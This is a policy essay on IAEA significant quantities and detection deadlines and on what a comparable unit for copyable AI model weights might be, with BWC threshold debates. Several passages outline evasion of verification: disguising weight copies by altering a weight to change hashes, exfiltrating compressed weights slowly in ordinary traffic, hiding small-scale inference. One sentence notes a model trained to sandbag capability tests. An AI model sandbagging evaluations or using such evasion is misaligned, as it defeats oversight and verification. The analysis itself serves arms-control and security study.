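# Significant quantities and detection deadlines for AI models that can be copied

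## What the IAEA counts and how quickly it aims to notice a loss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether civil nuclear material stays in civil use. It plans its inspections around two figures, the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb and the time within which inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing. It is unclear whether an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence could have equivalents, because the holder of an AI model can copy it while the original stays in place and quickly put the copy to use, and newer models may surpass it within months.

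The IAEA uses the nuclear figures to check compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every member state apart from the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The resulting agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Its paragraph 28 defines the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Because the objective includes "purposes unknown", inspectors need not show that a state is building a bomb, only that material has left peaceful use and the state cannot account for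 it.

An early draft of the paragraph required less than the final version. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, trace it to a plan for measuring "material unaccounted for", the difference between a plant's recorded stock and what its staff measure. The negotiators preferred to refer to detecting diversion because seals and cameras could help with that too. Material accountancy, which checks measured stocks against recorded ones, still remained the measure "of fundamental importance".

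Nobody had yet defined how much material was significant or how soon detection had to come to be timely. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, that job fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. The panel worked on it for several years and decided that four things needed numbers: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion, and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent the IAEA its estimates as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

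The provisional numbers are still in use. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who points out that the uranium values in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, from 1980, still underlie its inspection goals. The glossary has no legal status, according to its foreword, so the numbers began as planning advice and legally remain so.

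### The significant quantity

The current edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA 2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The SQ is 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as high enriched when that share is at least 20 percent. Plutonium, uranium-233, and high enriched uranium are "direct use" materials, which a weapon maker could use without enriching them further or converting them into another material in a reactor. The SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235 for low enriched uranium, 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each for depleted uranium and thorium.

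The SQ gives inspectors a size of loss to plan against. Moore rejects the common descriptions of it as the amount in one bomb or the least that would make one. The figure includes an allowance for material unavoidably wasted in conversion and manufacturing, and the glossary warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that keeps a chain reaction going. A few missing grams at a plant are a bookkeeping question for the Agency, but the 2001 edition of the glossary treats a case where 8 kg of plutonium may be missing as a possible anomaly. The Agency can regard its inspection goal as met only if it resolves that anomaly in time.

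The Agency accepts some chance of missing the loss of an SQ. That earlier edition, IAEA (2002), gives two settings for the chance that accountancy checks will reveal a diversion: 90 percent where inspectors want a high probability and 20 percent where they accept a low one. The Agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent or less. The 20 percent setting makes sense mainly as a deterrent, since a state that diverted material would still have a one-in-five chance of being caught by the check.

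A single weight per material also does not reflect large differences in quality. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog by nonproliferation specialists, put the critical mass of uranium enriched to 20 percent, with a reflector around it, at about 400 kg, compared with 28 kg at 90 percent. The SQ of 25 kg of uranium-235 is the amount in about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent, which is roughly the critical mass, or in 125 kg at 20 percent, which is less than a third of the critical mass (own arithmetic).

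Another IAEA unit, the "effective kilogram", does adjust for this by multiplying the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. By that rule, 100 kg of uranium at 20 percent is 4 effective kilograms. This discounts less enriched uranium smoothly, whereas the SQ has a step at 20 percent, which is cruder but easy to apply.

Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20 percent, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield 79 to 80 kg of product at 93.5 percent after further enrichment. One SQ of low enriched uranium would therefore become about three SQs of high enriched uranium. The larger allowance for low enriched uranium makes sense only because the state would still need time to enrich it further. The IAEA thus accepts a larger unit where the route to a weapon takes longer.

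### Conversion time and the timeliness goals

The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each form of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal components for a weapon. The table lists these estimates, which are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries, alongside the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001 edition) |
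| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that all the conversion and manufacturing plants already exist, that the state has tested its processes (for example, by making dummy components out of substitute materials), and that it has built, assembled and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. They include only the time needed for the chemistry and metalwork, and leave out the time needed to carry the material to the conversion plant, assemble the device and do anything afterwards. These choices make the estimates shorter than the time a real programme would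 take to get from diversion to bomb, so inspectors err on the side of caution.

Cochran, who criticises much else in the system, tested the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal against history and found it reasonable. The American programme had finished and tested the non-nuclear parts of the Hiroshima bomb before it had enough uranium. He estimates that Oak Ridge, the enrichment site, had not produced enough before about 14 July 1945. The last components left New Mexico by plane on 26 July. Allowing two days for the metal to travel from Oak Ridge, he concludes that the Los Alamos laboratory made the final pieces in nine days or less. This is only one case, and he had to infer the production dates, but it shows that people achieved the estimated pace with the methods of 1945.

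He has more doubts about the longer estimates, because those depend heavily on what a state has ready. The clearest example is irradiated fuel, from which a state must first separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Cochran cites a study in which Oak Ridge National Laboratory judged that a small, crude plant could start work four to six months after construction began and could deliver its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. The delay is therefore about a week if the state has already built such a plant in secret, and roughly four to six months if it has not.

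Enrichment is similar. Cochran calculates that a state starting from fresh reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent needs over 80 percent less enrichment work than one starting from natural uranium, if it is willing to leave a good deal of uranium-235 in the waste. He would therefore put the conversion time for low enriched uranium at weeks to months if the state might have a small hidden centrifuge plant.

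The IAEA used the detection goals in the right-hand column of the table to decide how often to inspect. According to the 2001 edition, detection time should roughly match conversion time. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, likewise describes the goals as based on whether the Agency can detect the diversion of an SQ within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. The published goals do not fit that description very well. The one-month goal is at least three times the conversion time for metal, and the other goals equal or exceed the longest conversion times in their ranges.

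Cochran calls the gap for metal puzzling and would set every goal at the shortest time in the corresponding range. He also worries that even prompt detection may leave diplomats no time to respond. He notes that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because resources were limited and member states resisted.

The IAEA needs both a quantity and a time because a state can take material in two ways. In an abrupt diversion, the state removes an SQ from the declared stock in a single action. The 2022 edition adds that a smaller removal may also count as abrupt if it makes up a large fraction of the stock. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion by visiting between full stocktakings, and the timeliness goals determine how often they visit.

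In a protracted diversion, the state takes small amounts that add up to an SQ over a material balance period, the roughly one-year interval between full stocktakings. Interim visits may well miss each small removal, but the full stocktaking should reveal the total if the plant's measurements are good enough.

The IAEA may not be able to meet its detection goals at a large plant. Cochran puts the normal mismatch between records and measurements at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 percent of the material processed. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent power-reactor fuel a year, with about 1 percent plutonium in it, processes some 800 kg of plutonium. The mismatch would be 4 to 8 kg a year, or half an SQ to one SQ. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran argues that a state could take an SQ from one of those in about a month without detection. *Are IAEA Safeguards on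 Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that technical and political obstacles prevented the Agency from meeting its detection goals at large plants of this type. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* later treated Miller's paper as seminal.

The timing rules have since become more flexible. The chapter on safeguards concepts in the 2022 glossary has no entry for the goals of one month, three months and one year. The 2001 glossary defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an "acquisition path", a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ in metal form. For example, a state could divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess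 it at a declared plant, and convert the product into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors have a chance to detect each step, so they may still catch the attempt in time if they miss the first removal.

The new definition reflects a change in how the Agency plans. The older rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria, prescribed activities and their frequency for each type of facility, and was based on the assumption that any state might have the means to finish a weapon. Since the early 2000s the IAEA has drawn up State-level approaches, which are plans for individual countries that take account of their fuel cycle, their cooperation and the Agency's experience there. Each plan has performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

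Bytchkov and Carlson give the example of light water reactors. The Criteria call for closing the books every year, but operators often refuel less than once a year, and refuelling is the efficient time to check. Under a State-level approach, the Agency may wait until refuelling if it is satisfied with its checks on the state's ability to make fuel and separate plutonium.

Parts of the old system remain. In the 2022 glossary, the inspection goal still has a timeliness component, conversion time is still tied to the Criteria, and the Criteria are still the main fallback for countries without a State-level approach. Outsiders can see less under the more flexible system because State-level approaches are internal documents. In the early 2010s, some governments objected that the method might discriminate between states or let political factors in, and the Agency had to issue two reports to explain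 it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found no information on the attainment of inspection goals in the IAEA's implementation report for 2015 (FDD, 2017).

The SQ has stayed the same throughout these changes. The Agency now aims to notice a loss sooner in some countries than in others, but it uses the same SQ for all of them.

### Are the quantities too large?

The main complaint about the SQ is that skilled designers need far less material. In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, called on the IAEA to cut its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of eight. The NRDC report making this case called the official numbers outdated, technically erroneous and even dangerous. Cochran, who wrote it with Christopher Paine, repeated the claim in 2005 and reprinted their estimates of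 how much material a pure fission weapon requires, which vary with the explosive yield and the designers' skill. The estimates for the lowest and highest yields he lists compare with the IAEA values as follows, in kilograms.

| Material and yield | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill | IAEA value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, 1 kiloton | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Plutonium, 20 kilotons | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | 8 |
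| High enriched uranium, 1 kiloton | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 25 |
| High enriched uranium, 20 kilotons | 16 | 9 | 5 | 25 |

The comparison for uranium is slightly inexact because the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in the metal. The table shows that the factor of eight applies to plutonium when highly skilled designers accept the smallest yield. For low-skill designers who want 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, the IAEA's value exceeds NRDC's estimate by only about a third for plutonium and a little over half for uranium (own arithmetic). The allowance for manufacturing losses may explain some of these differences.

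So the two sides could agree on the physics and still disagree about the number, because they have different builders in mind. A figure of 8 kg is defensible if the worry is a state's first bomb, built by people with no experience. It is hard to defend for a state with good weapon designers, or for one that would be satisfied with a yield of one kiloton. The SQ's own definition weakens the IAEA's case, since it refers to the amount for which a device "cannot be excluded", and by NRDC's numbers even beginners could readily build a device with 3 kg of plutonium. Cochran's criticism seems right as a reading of the definition, though "eight times too high" is the extreme case.

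The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary, which fits the pattern in the table. He also refers readers to a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko. Its title asks whether it is time for a closer look at the values.

According to Moore, the values stay in place largely because of money. The IAEA aims to inspect often enough that a state cannot divert an SQ between visits. If the plutonium value fell from 8 kg to 4 kg, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent. The IAEA is chronically short of funds, so any change becomes a political fight among its members.

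The doubling is a rule of thumb that makes sense for a plant producing plutonium at a steady rate, since 4 kg accumulates in half the time that 8 kg does. At a store that already holds many SQs, a state could take one on any day under either definition, so the conversion time matters more to the schedule than the quantity does. At large reprocessing plants the problem would be measurement, which more frequent visits would not fix. On Cochran's percentages, a commercial plant ten times the size of the pilot plant described earlier would have a mismatch of 40 to 80 kg a year, which is five to ten SQs today and would be ten to twenty under the lower value (own arithmetic).

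These arguments defend 8 kg as a planning figure that the Agency has the resources to inspect against, not as a physical threshold. Moore concedes that the system arguably has a "hole" if a state can divert enough material for a weapon while staying under the SQ, and says members should recognise this and keep it under review.

### Diversion and theft

Everything so far concerns diversion, in which the party that rightfully holds the material secretly moves it to a forbidden use. Under the non-proliferation treaty that party is a state, and it controls the site, the staff and the records. Inspectors therefore have to assume that the state may be lying. The 2022 glossary lists ways a state might hide a loss, such as falsifying reports, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, tampering with seals and cameras, keeping inspectors out of a room, or borrowing material from another plant during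 an inspection.

When an outsider or a rogue employee steals material, by contrast, the holder is the victim and has every reason to count its stock honestly and raise the alarm. The thief does not control the accounts and may not care about keeping the loss secret for long. The state concerned is responsible for the guards, barriers and access rules that protect against theft. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225, have their own categories and amounts for this purpose, separate from the SQs.

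Public arguments often mix the two. NRDC supported its call for lower SQs partly by pointing to seizures of kilogram quantities of stolen Russian material on the black market. The seizures were good evidence of theft, but they bear less directly on how large a plutonium loss inspectors should be allowed to miss at a declared plant in a state under safeguards. NRDC connected the two subjects because the press and policymakers were using the SQ to judge what terrorist groups could build, although SAGSI had not designed it for that purpose.

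The same distinction between diversion and theft applies to AI models. A government diverts a declared model when it secretly uses it for a purpose it has promised to avoid, whereas a spy who copies the model from the company that trained it is committing theft. The company's own alarms might detect the spy, but if the company is working with the government, nobody inside has a reason to report the diversion.

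### What there is to count in AI

The kind of AI model discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The weights hold what the model has learned and are stored as an ordinary computer file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes (own arithmetic), which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Training produces the weights. A developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, or sets it problems to solve, and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. For the most capable models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with far less data and computation, to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. It does not change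 the weights, but it still needs chips, and serving many users or running many copies at once needs a great many of them.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run's total FLOP measures how much computation it used, much as kilowatt-hours measure how much electricity a building used. A data centre's capacity is the rate at which it can compute. This is often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, that would provide the same computing speed as the centre's mix of chips. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

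One H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. A hundred thousand of them, at 40 percent of that speed, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days (own arithmetic). Ten thousand would take about nine and a half months.

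## Conceptual analysis: what one unit means when the item can be copied

Model weights look more like plutonium than anything else an inspector could count in AI, because they are what a thief or a cheating government would want. They are also the hardest to count. Nuclear material accountancy depends on the fact that plutonium removed from a store is no longer there, but a copied file stays where it was.

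### The material balance

At a full stocktaking, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for as follows:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Receipts include anything the plant has produced, and removals include shipments and known losses. If the measurements are perfect and nobody has taken anything, the answer is zero.

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg to a fuel plant. According to the books, the closing stock should be 105 kg. If the operator has secretly taken 8 kg, inspectors will measure 97 kg. The balance is then 100 + 20 − 15 − 97 = 8 kg, or one SQ. Hiding the loss would create further discrepancies that inspectors could find. If the operator invented a shipment, the supposed recipient's books would not match. If it put dummy containers on the shelves, an inspector with a radiation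 detector might notice.

Suppose an AI company declares one copy of a model that an agreement covers. It receives and ships no copies during the year. An employee, on government orders, copies the file onto a drive and takes it out of the building. At the end of the year inspectors find one copy, and the balance is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. More precise measurement would not reveal the extra copy, because the records already match the stock.

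Strictly speaking, the company's books leave out two events. The company produced a second copy, which counts as a receipt, and that copy left the site, which counts as a removal. With both included, the balance is still zero (1 + 1 − 1 − 1). Inspectors would detect the copying only if the second file were still on the premises when they came, and they would then find a surplus. Copying is therefore closer to undeclared production of nuclear material than to taking material from a declared stock.

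Nuclear safeguards have failed most seriously at detecting undeclared production. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under standard safeguards agreements. Negotiators had designed those agreements around declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the IAEA began taking environmental samples, and dozens of states accepted Additional Protocols, which give inspectors wider access.

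The new methods work partly because nuclear material leaves traces. Samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained man-made uranium particles, which Iran struggled to explain. Copying a file may leave an entry in a computer log, but the party diverting the file also controls the log.

### Four things an agreement could count

The kilogram is a good unit for plutonium because inspectors can weigh the material, moving it does not change the total, and more of it makes more bombs. For AI, there are at least four candidate units. An agreement could count complete copies of the models it covers. It could set a capability level, meaning a score on tests of dangerous abilities. It could limit running capacity, which is how many instances of a model someone can run and how fast. Or it could limit training capacity, which is how large a training run someone can carry out.

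| Candidate unit | Can inspectors measure it? | Is it conserved? | Does it track the harm feared? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete copy of a covered model | Only the declared copies | No | For a holder's first copy, much less for later ones |
| Capability level | Roughly, through tests | No, further training can raise it | Yes, if the tests cover the right abilities |
| Running capacity | Chips well, instances per chip less well | Chips are; the use of them is not | Where the harm depends on scale |
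| Training capacity | Yes, from chips, speed and time | Chips are; the use of them is not | For new models, not for copied ones |

An inspector can confirm that a declared file is the declared model by computing a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. This works well when the holder is honest, but a dishonest holder can disguise a copy by changing one weight slightly, which gives the file a new hash and leaves the model just as capable.

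A second 8 kg of plutonium makes a second bomb possible, whereas a second copy of a file is little more than a backup. Anyone with one copy can make as many more as they have storage for, so the important step is getting the first. The number of files in the world is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and the number of separate holders is a better one.

Once someone has a copy of the model, what they can do with it depends on how many chips they have. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs at least 25 of them to hold one working set. Someone with 1,000 H100s could load up to 40 sets at once, whether they had taken one copy of the file or a thousand (own arithmetic). Each set can answer many requests at the same time, but the number of chips still limits the total.

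**Capability.** A capability level would determine which models fall under the strictest rules, as enrichment does for uranium. In Baker's example, developers must stop training a model if its offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. A test result is a lower bound on capability, because users may get more out of a model with better instructions, extra tools or more computation per answer. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the test to stay below the set level.

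The capability level is not fixed either. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent stays below that level unless someone has an enrichment plant, but a developer can fine-tune a model past the capability threshold after an evaluation has placed it below. Abilities can also spread through distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without using its weights. A level that only a few models reach this year may soon be common.

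Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn raise a more basic difficulty in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers. They argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence might one day have an all-or-nothing effect, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

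Enrichment is also a gradual scale, but the IAEA could use physics to decide where to draw a line. The critical mass of uranium falls steeply as enrichment rises, so material above the line is much more useful to a bomb maker than material below it. A capability line for AI would rest on judgement about which abilities are dangerous and how well test scores predict them, so it would be more arbitrary, though not useless.

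**Running capacity.** Chips are physical objects, so removing a thousand of them from a data centre leaves a thousand empty slots, and material balance accounting works again. The number of instances those chips can run is harder to determine, because better software lets the same hardware run more of them.

A greater problem is that an operator can misuse chips without moving them. The hardware list would still balance if the machines ran a forbidden model at night, so inspectors would also need to check how the chips' time is used. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator's declared jobs account for 7 million of those, the remaining 200,000 equal about 280 chips running all month, enough for eleven working sets of the trillion-weight model (own arithmetic). Unlike a count of files, this calculation can leave an unexplained remainder. It depends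 on accurate records, which is why Baker's example of a useful chip mechanism is an activity log that shows whether someone has tampered with it. An operator could still record forbidden work as a permitted job.

Running capacity is a better indicator of some harms than of others. Attacking thousands of computer networks at once, or automating a research laboratory, takes many instances, but one may be enough to help someone with a single weapon design.

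**Training capacity** corresponds to an enrichment plant in the nuclear case, since both produce the dangerous item from less dangerous inputs. Any estimate based on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run goes out of date as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Baker notes that a threshold would ideally fall to match these gains.

This unit's main weakness is that it does not cover copies. A state that has secretly taken a finished model does not need to repeat the training. It may want to fine-tune the model, but a limit high enough to allow ordinary commercial work would probably allow that too.

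None of the four can replace the SQ on its own. The nearest equivalent would combine two of them, a capability level to identify which models matter and a count of chips to measure how much anyone can do with them. The nuclear system also combines two measures, enrichment for the category of uranium and kilograms for the amount. But those both describe the same object, whereas the capability level describes a file and the chip count describes the machines that run it, which can be in a different country.

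### Incomplete and compressed copies

If one complete copy is the unit, someone has to decide what counts as complete. A model passes its input through a long series of layers, and a file with some of them missing will not work properly. But the holder could put fresh weights in the gap and train the model until it recovers. If enough layers were missing, this repair would cost as much as training a new model, and finding that number would take experiments.

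Compression also lets someone have the model without having the full file. Developers already store weights with fewer digits to make models cheaper to run, but they need the result to be ready for immediate use, whereas a thief can wait. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that files can be made much smaller if they don't have to decompress quickly, and that the thief can later expand them and fine-tune the model to recover performance at far lower cost than training from scratch.

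This affects how long inspectors or security staff have to notice a theft. Moving two terabytes off a site at 10 gigabytes a day, hidden in ordinary traffic, would take 200 days. If the thief could compress each weight from 16 bits to 2 and still repair the model afterwards, the transfer would take 25 days (own arithmetic). Such a theft resembles a protracted diversion, except that a year-end stocktaking would not reveal the total taken.

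One unit would therefore be better defined as any data from which the holder could restore the covered abilities for less than a stated fraction of the original training cost, rather than as a size in bytes. The SQ's allowance for manufacturing waste serves a similar purpose, but the IAEA can express it in kilograms and keep it unchanged for decades. The equivalent for weights would change with every improvement in compression or fine-tuning.

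### Why deletion is hard to prove

An agreement might require a state to give up a model it already has. Even if the state shreds every drive at a declared site in front of inspectors, it may have lost nothing, because one remaining copy is as good as all of them. By contrast, a state that dilutes 100 kg of high enriched uranium in front of inspectors has 100 kg less, whatever else it may be hiding.

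To be confident that a model is gone, inspectors would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere. Nuclear inspectors find a version of this problem difficult, even though producing nuclear material leaves evidence. The first inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. South Africa's government cooperated in dismantling its weapons programme, and the IAEA learned from the experience what it takes to verify that nothing undeclared remains. The IAEA is often slow to reach that conclusion even where it has wide access. Baker notes that its evaluations for 2021 were still open for 60 of the 132 states with Additional Protocols in force.

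A hidden copy of a model is much easier to keep than a hidden plant. It fits on a drive, emits nothing and needs no staff. A developer can embed a forensic watermark, a pattern in the weights that identifies where a copy came from. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes this as a particularly appealing defence. The watermark would help establish responsibility after someone had found a copy, but it would not help anyone find it.

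It may be more practical to look for the use of a copy, since weights do nothing until someone runs them. But use can begin on a small scale, which makes it hard to detect. The 25 chips in the earlier example would fit in four servers of eight chips each (own arithmetic), which are easy to hide in an office building. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing a state that tried to run the model on tens of thousands of chips.

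### Biological weapons: a threshold for something that grows

Arms control already covers biological agents, which multiply, as AI models can. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits states from holding biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It gives no figures and has no formal verification system. In 1994 its members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol to strengthen it, and the negotiators soon disagreed about whether to specify the permitted quantities in numbers.

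The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000) contains the draft as it stood that February, with brackets around passages that states had not agreed on. One proposal would have set two thresholds for each listed agent at biological defence facilities. A facility holding more than the lower amount would have had to declare this every year, and no facility could have held more than the upper amount. Material in day-to-day use, or used to make vaccines and similar products, would not have counted.

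The draft even had formulas. For living agents, the calculation started from the largest mass of material a facility could hold and turned it into a number of effective doses:

K = d × 1000 × b / a

Here d is the mass in kilograms, b is the concentration of the agent per millilitre, and a is the amount that makes one effective dose. A facility with a weaker culture could then hold more of it, up to the same number of doses. The IAEA's effective kilogram uses the same idea. The negotiators still had to agree on all three values.

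For toxins, which do not reproduce, the draft was more specific. It suggested that states declare holdings above 5, 100 or 500 milligrams, depending on how poisonous the toxin was. Another passage gave an example of a storage limit for botulinum toxin: 300 doses of 100 micrograms each, at a concentration of 10 micrograms per millilitre, came to 3 kg of material. That material would contain 30 milligrams of toxin, six times the 5-milligram threshold for declaration in the other proposal (own arithmetic). The figures were only illustrations, but they show that negotiators could at least discuss a fixed amount of toxin in concrete terms.

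A footnote in the draft records both sides of the dispute without naming states. Supporters considered threshold quantities essential for effective verification. They pointed out that the group's mandate specifically mentioned them, and denied that the thresholds would change what the convention prohibits.

Opponents replied that nobody can say what a peaceful quantity is without knowing the circumstances. Even a small amount could violate the convention if the purpose was hostile, and a threshold for defensive work could give cover to an offensive programme. They also objected that microorganisms replicate, so a facility at or below the threshold could exceed it "within a matter of hours". A culture that doubles every half hour grows about a thousandfold in five hours (own arithmetic).

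*The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) identifies Russia as the main advocate of thresholds. Ward says Russia proposed that facilities below the thresholds be presumed compliant, and that larger amounts be treated as initial evidence of a violation. He argues that this would have created legal "safe harbors" for offensive work, and he suspects that Russia wanted them to protect a weapons programme inherited from the Soviet Union. When Russia proposed in 1995 to define more than a dozen terms in the Biological Weapons Convention, a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant.

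Ward is plainly hostile to the Russian position, but Russia was not the only country interested in threshold quantities. The records of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, list a Ukrainian working paper on the subject. The argument about safe harbours does not depend on anyone's motives, however. If a small permitted stock can grow into a large one between two inspections, a limit on the stock restrains only those who intend to comply and gives everyone else a legal defence. The footnote's account of the supporters' case includes no answer to this.

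The IAEA avoids the legal half of the problem because diverting less than one SQ is still prohibited. A state may not divert 7 kg of plutonium even though the planning figure is 8 kg. An AI agreement could likewise design inspections to detect the loss of one copy, without making any smaller loss lawful. The practical half would remain, because inspectors cannot detect the loss by counting.

States could declare production or equipment instead of limiting the agents themselves. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had advised states to declare each year the scale on which they produced live agents for peaceful purposes. That would give other states something to check without calling any amount safe. The draft protocol also listed equipment to declare, including fermenters, the tanks used to grow microorganisms. One bracketed entry covered a site's total fermenter capacity, and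 another covered individual fermenters above 300 litres.

Chips play roughly the same role for model weights as fermenters do for a microbial culture. The weights and the culture are easy to hide and copy, but using either on a large scale requires equipment that is harder to hide. Safeguards on equipment are somewhat easier for AI, because far fewer manufacturers make advanced chips than make steel tanks.

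The protocol was never adopted. The United States withdrew its support in July 2001, although Ward believes the talks would have failed anyway. Thresholds were only one of several disputes. A working paper issued by the United Nations (2022) for a later review conference called for new negotiations on a protocol with lists of agents and equipment. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States has said it would oppose calls that ignore the technical and political problems of 2001.

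### Arguments over the nuclear analogy

Many researchers have looked to nuclear policy for ideas about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly do so. Critics of the analogy raise different objections, only some of which bear on whether AI could have a significant quantity (SQ).

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works because its members control materials that nobody can get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input, because anyone can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, and companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available. They accept that computing power comes closest, because a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the supply of advanced chips. But they expect Chinese companies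 to catch up eventually, and point to reports of large-scale smuggling in the meantime. They would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

This is a strong argument against trying to stop a country from acquiring AI, but a weaker one against safeguards, which apply to states that lawfully have the material and have agreed to let others check what they do with it. Such an agreement is still possible without a scarce input, but it is harder to verify, because inspectors can never assume that the declared models are the only ones.

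Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that researchers have not established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world, and that states will not act together until they agree on what the threat is. SAGSI, the advisory panel behind the SQ, could arrive at 8 kg of plutonium because everyone knew what a bomb was and roughly what it took to build one. Without an agreed harm to work back from, a significant quantity of AI has no clear meaning. *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's summary of Stewart's article, adds that AI is difficult to safeguard like nuclear material because it is intangible.

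Stewart's objection seems right for AI in general but less so for particular abilities. States would not have to settle whether AI might destroy the world before agreeing that they do not want a model to help amateurs make a biological weapon. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, complain more broadly that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation.

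Those who find the analogy useful mostly limit it to hardware. Baker considers only rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and concludes that states have managed similar verification problems before. For instance, data centre operators may not want to reveal where their sites are, but almost all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

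His optimism depends on someone developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the secrets on them, and on states setting up a limited system early, with powers they can easily extend. He thinks algorithms and data are harder to track than chips, so his conclusion applies to two of the candidate units, training capacity and perhaps running capacity, but helps little with copies.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses, without taking a position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. One of the three tools she discusses in detail is the physical inventory listing, the itemised list of nuclear material at a site that feeds into the material balance. Her equivalent is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, which includes networking and cooling equipment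 but not model weights.

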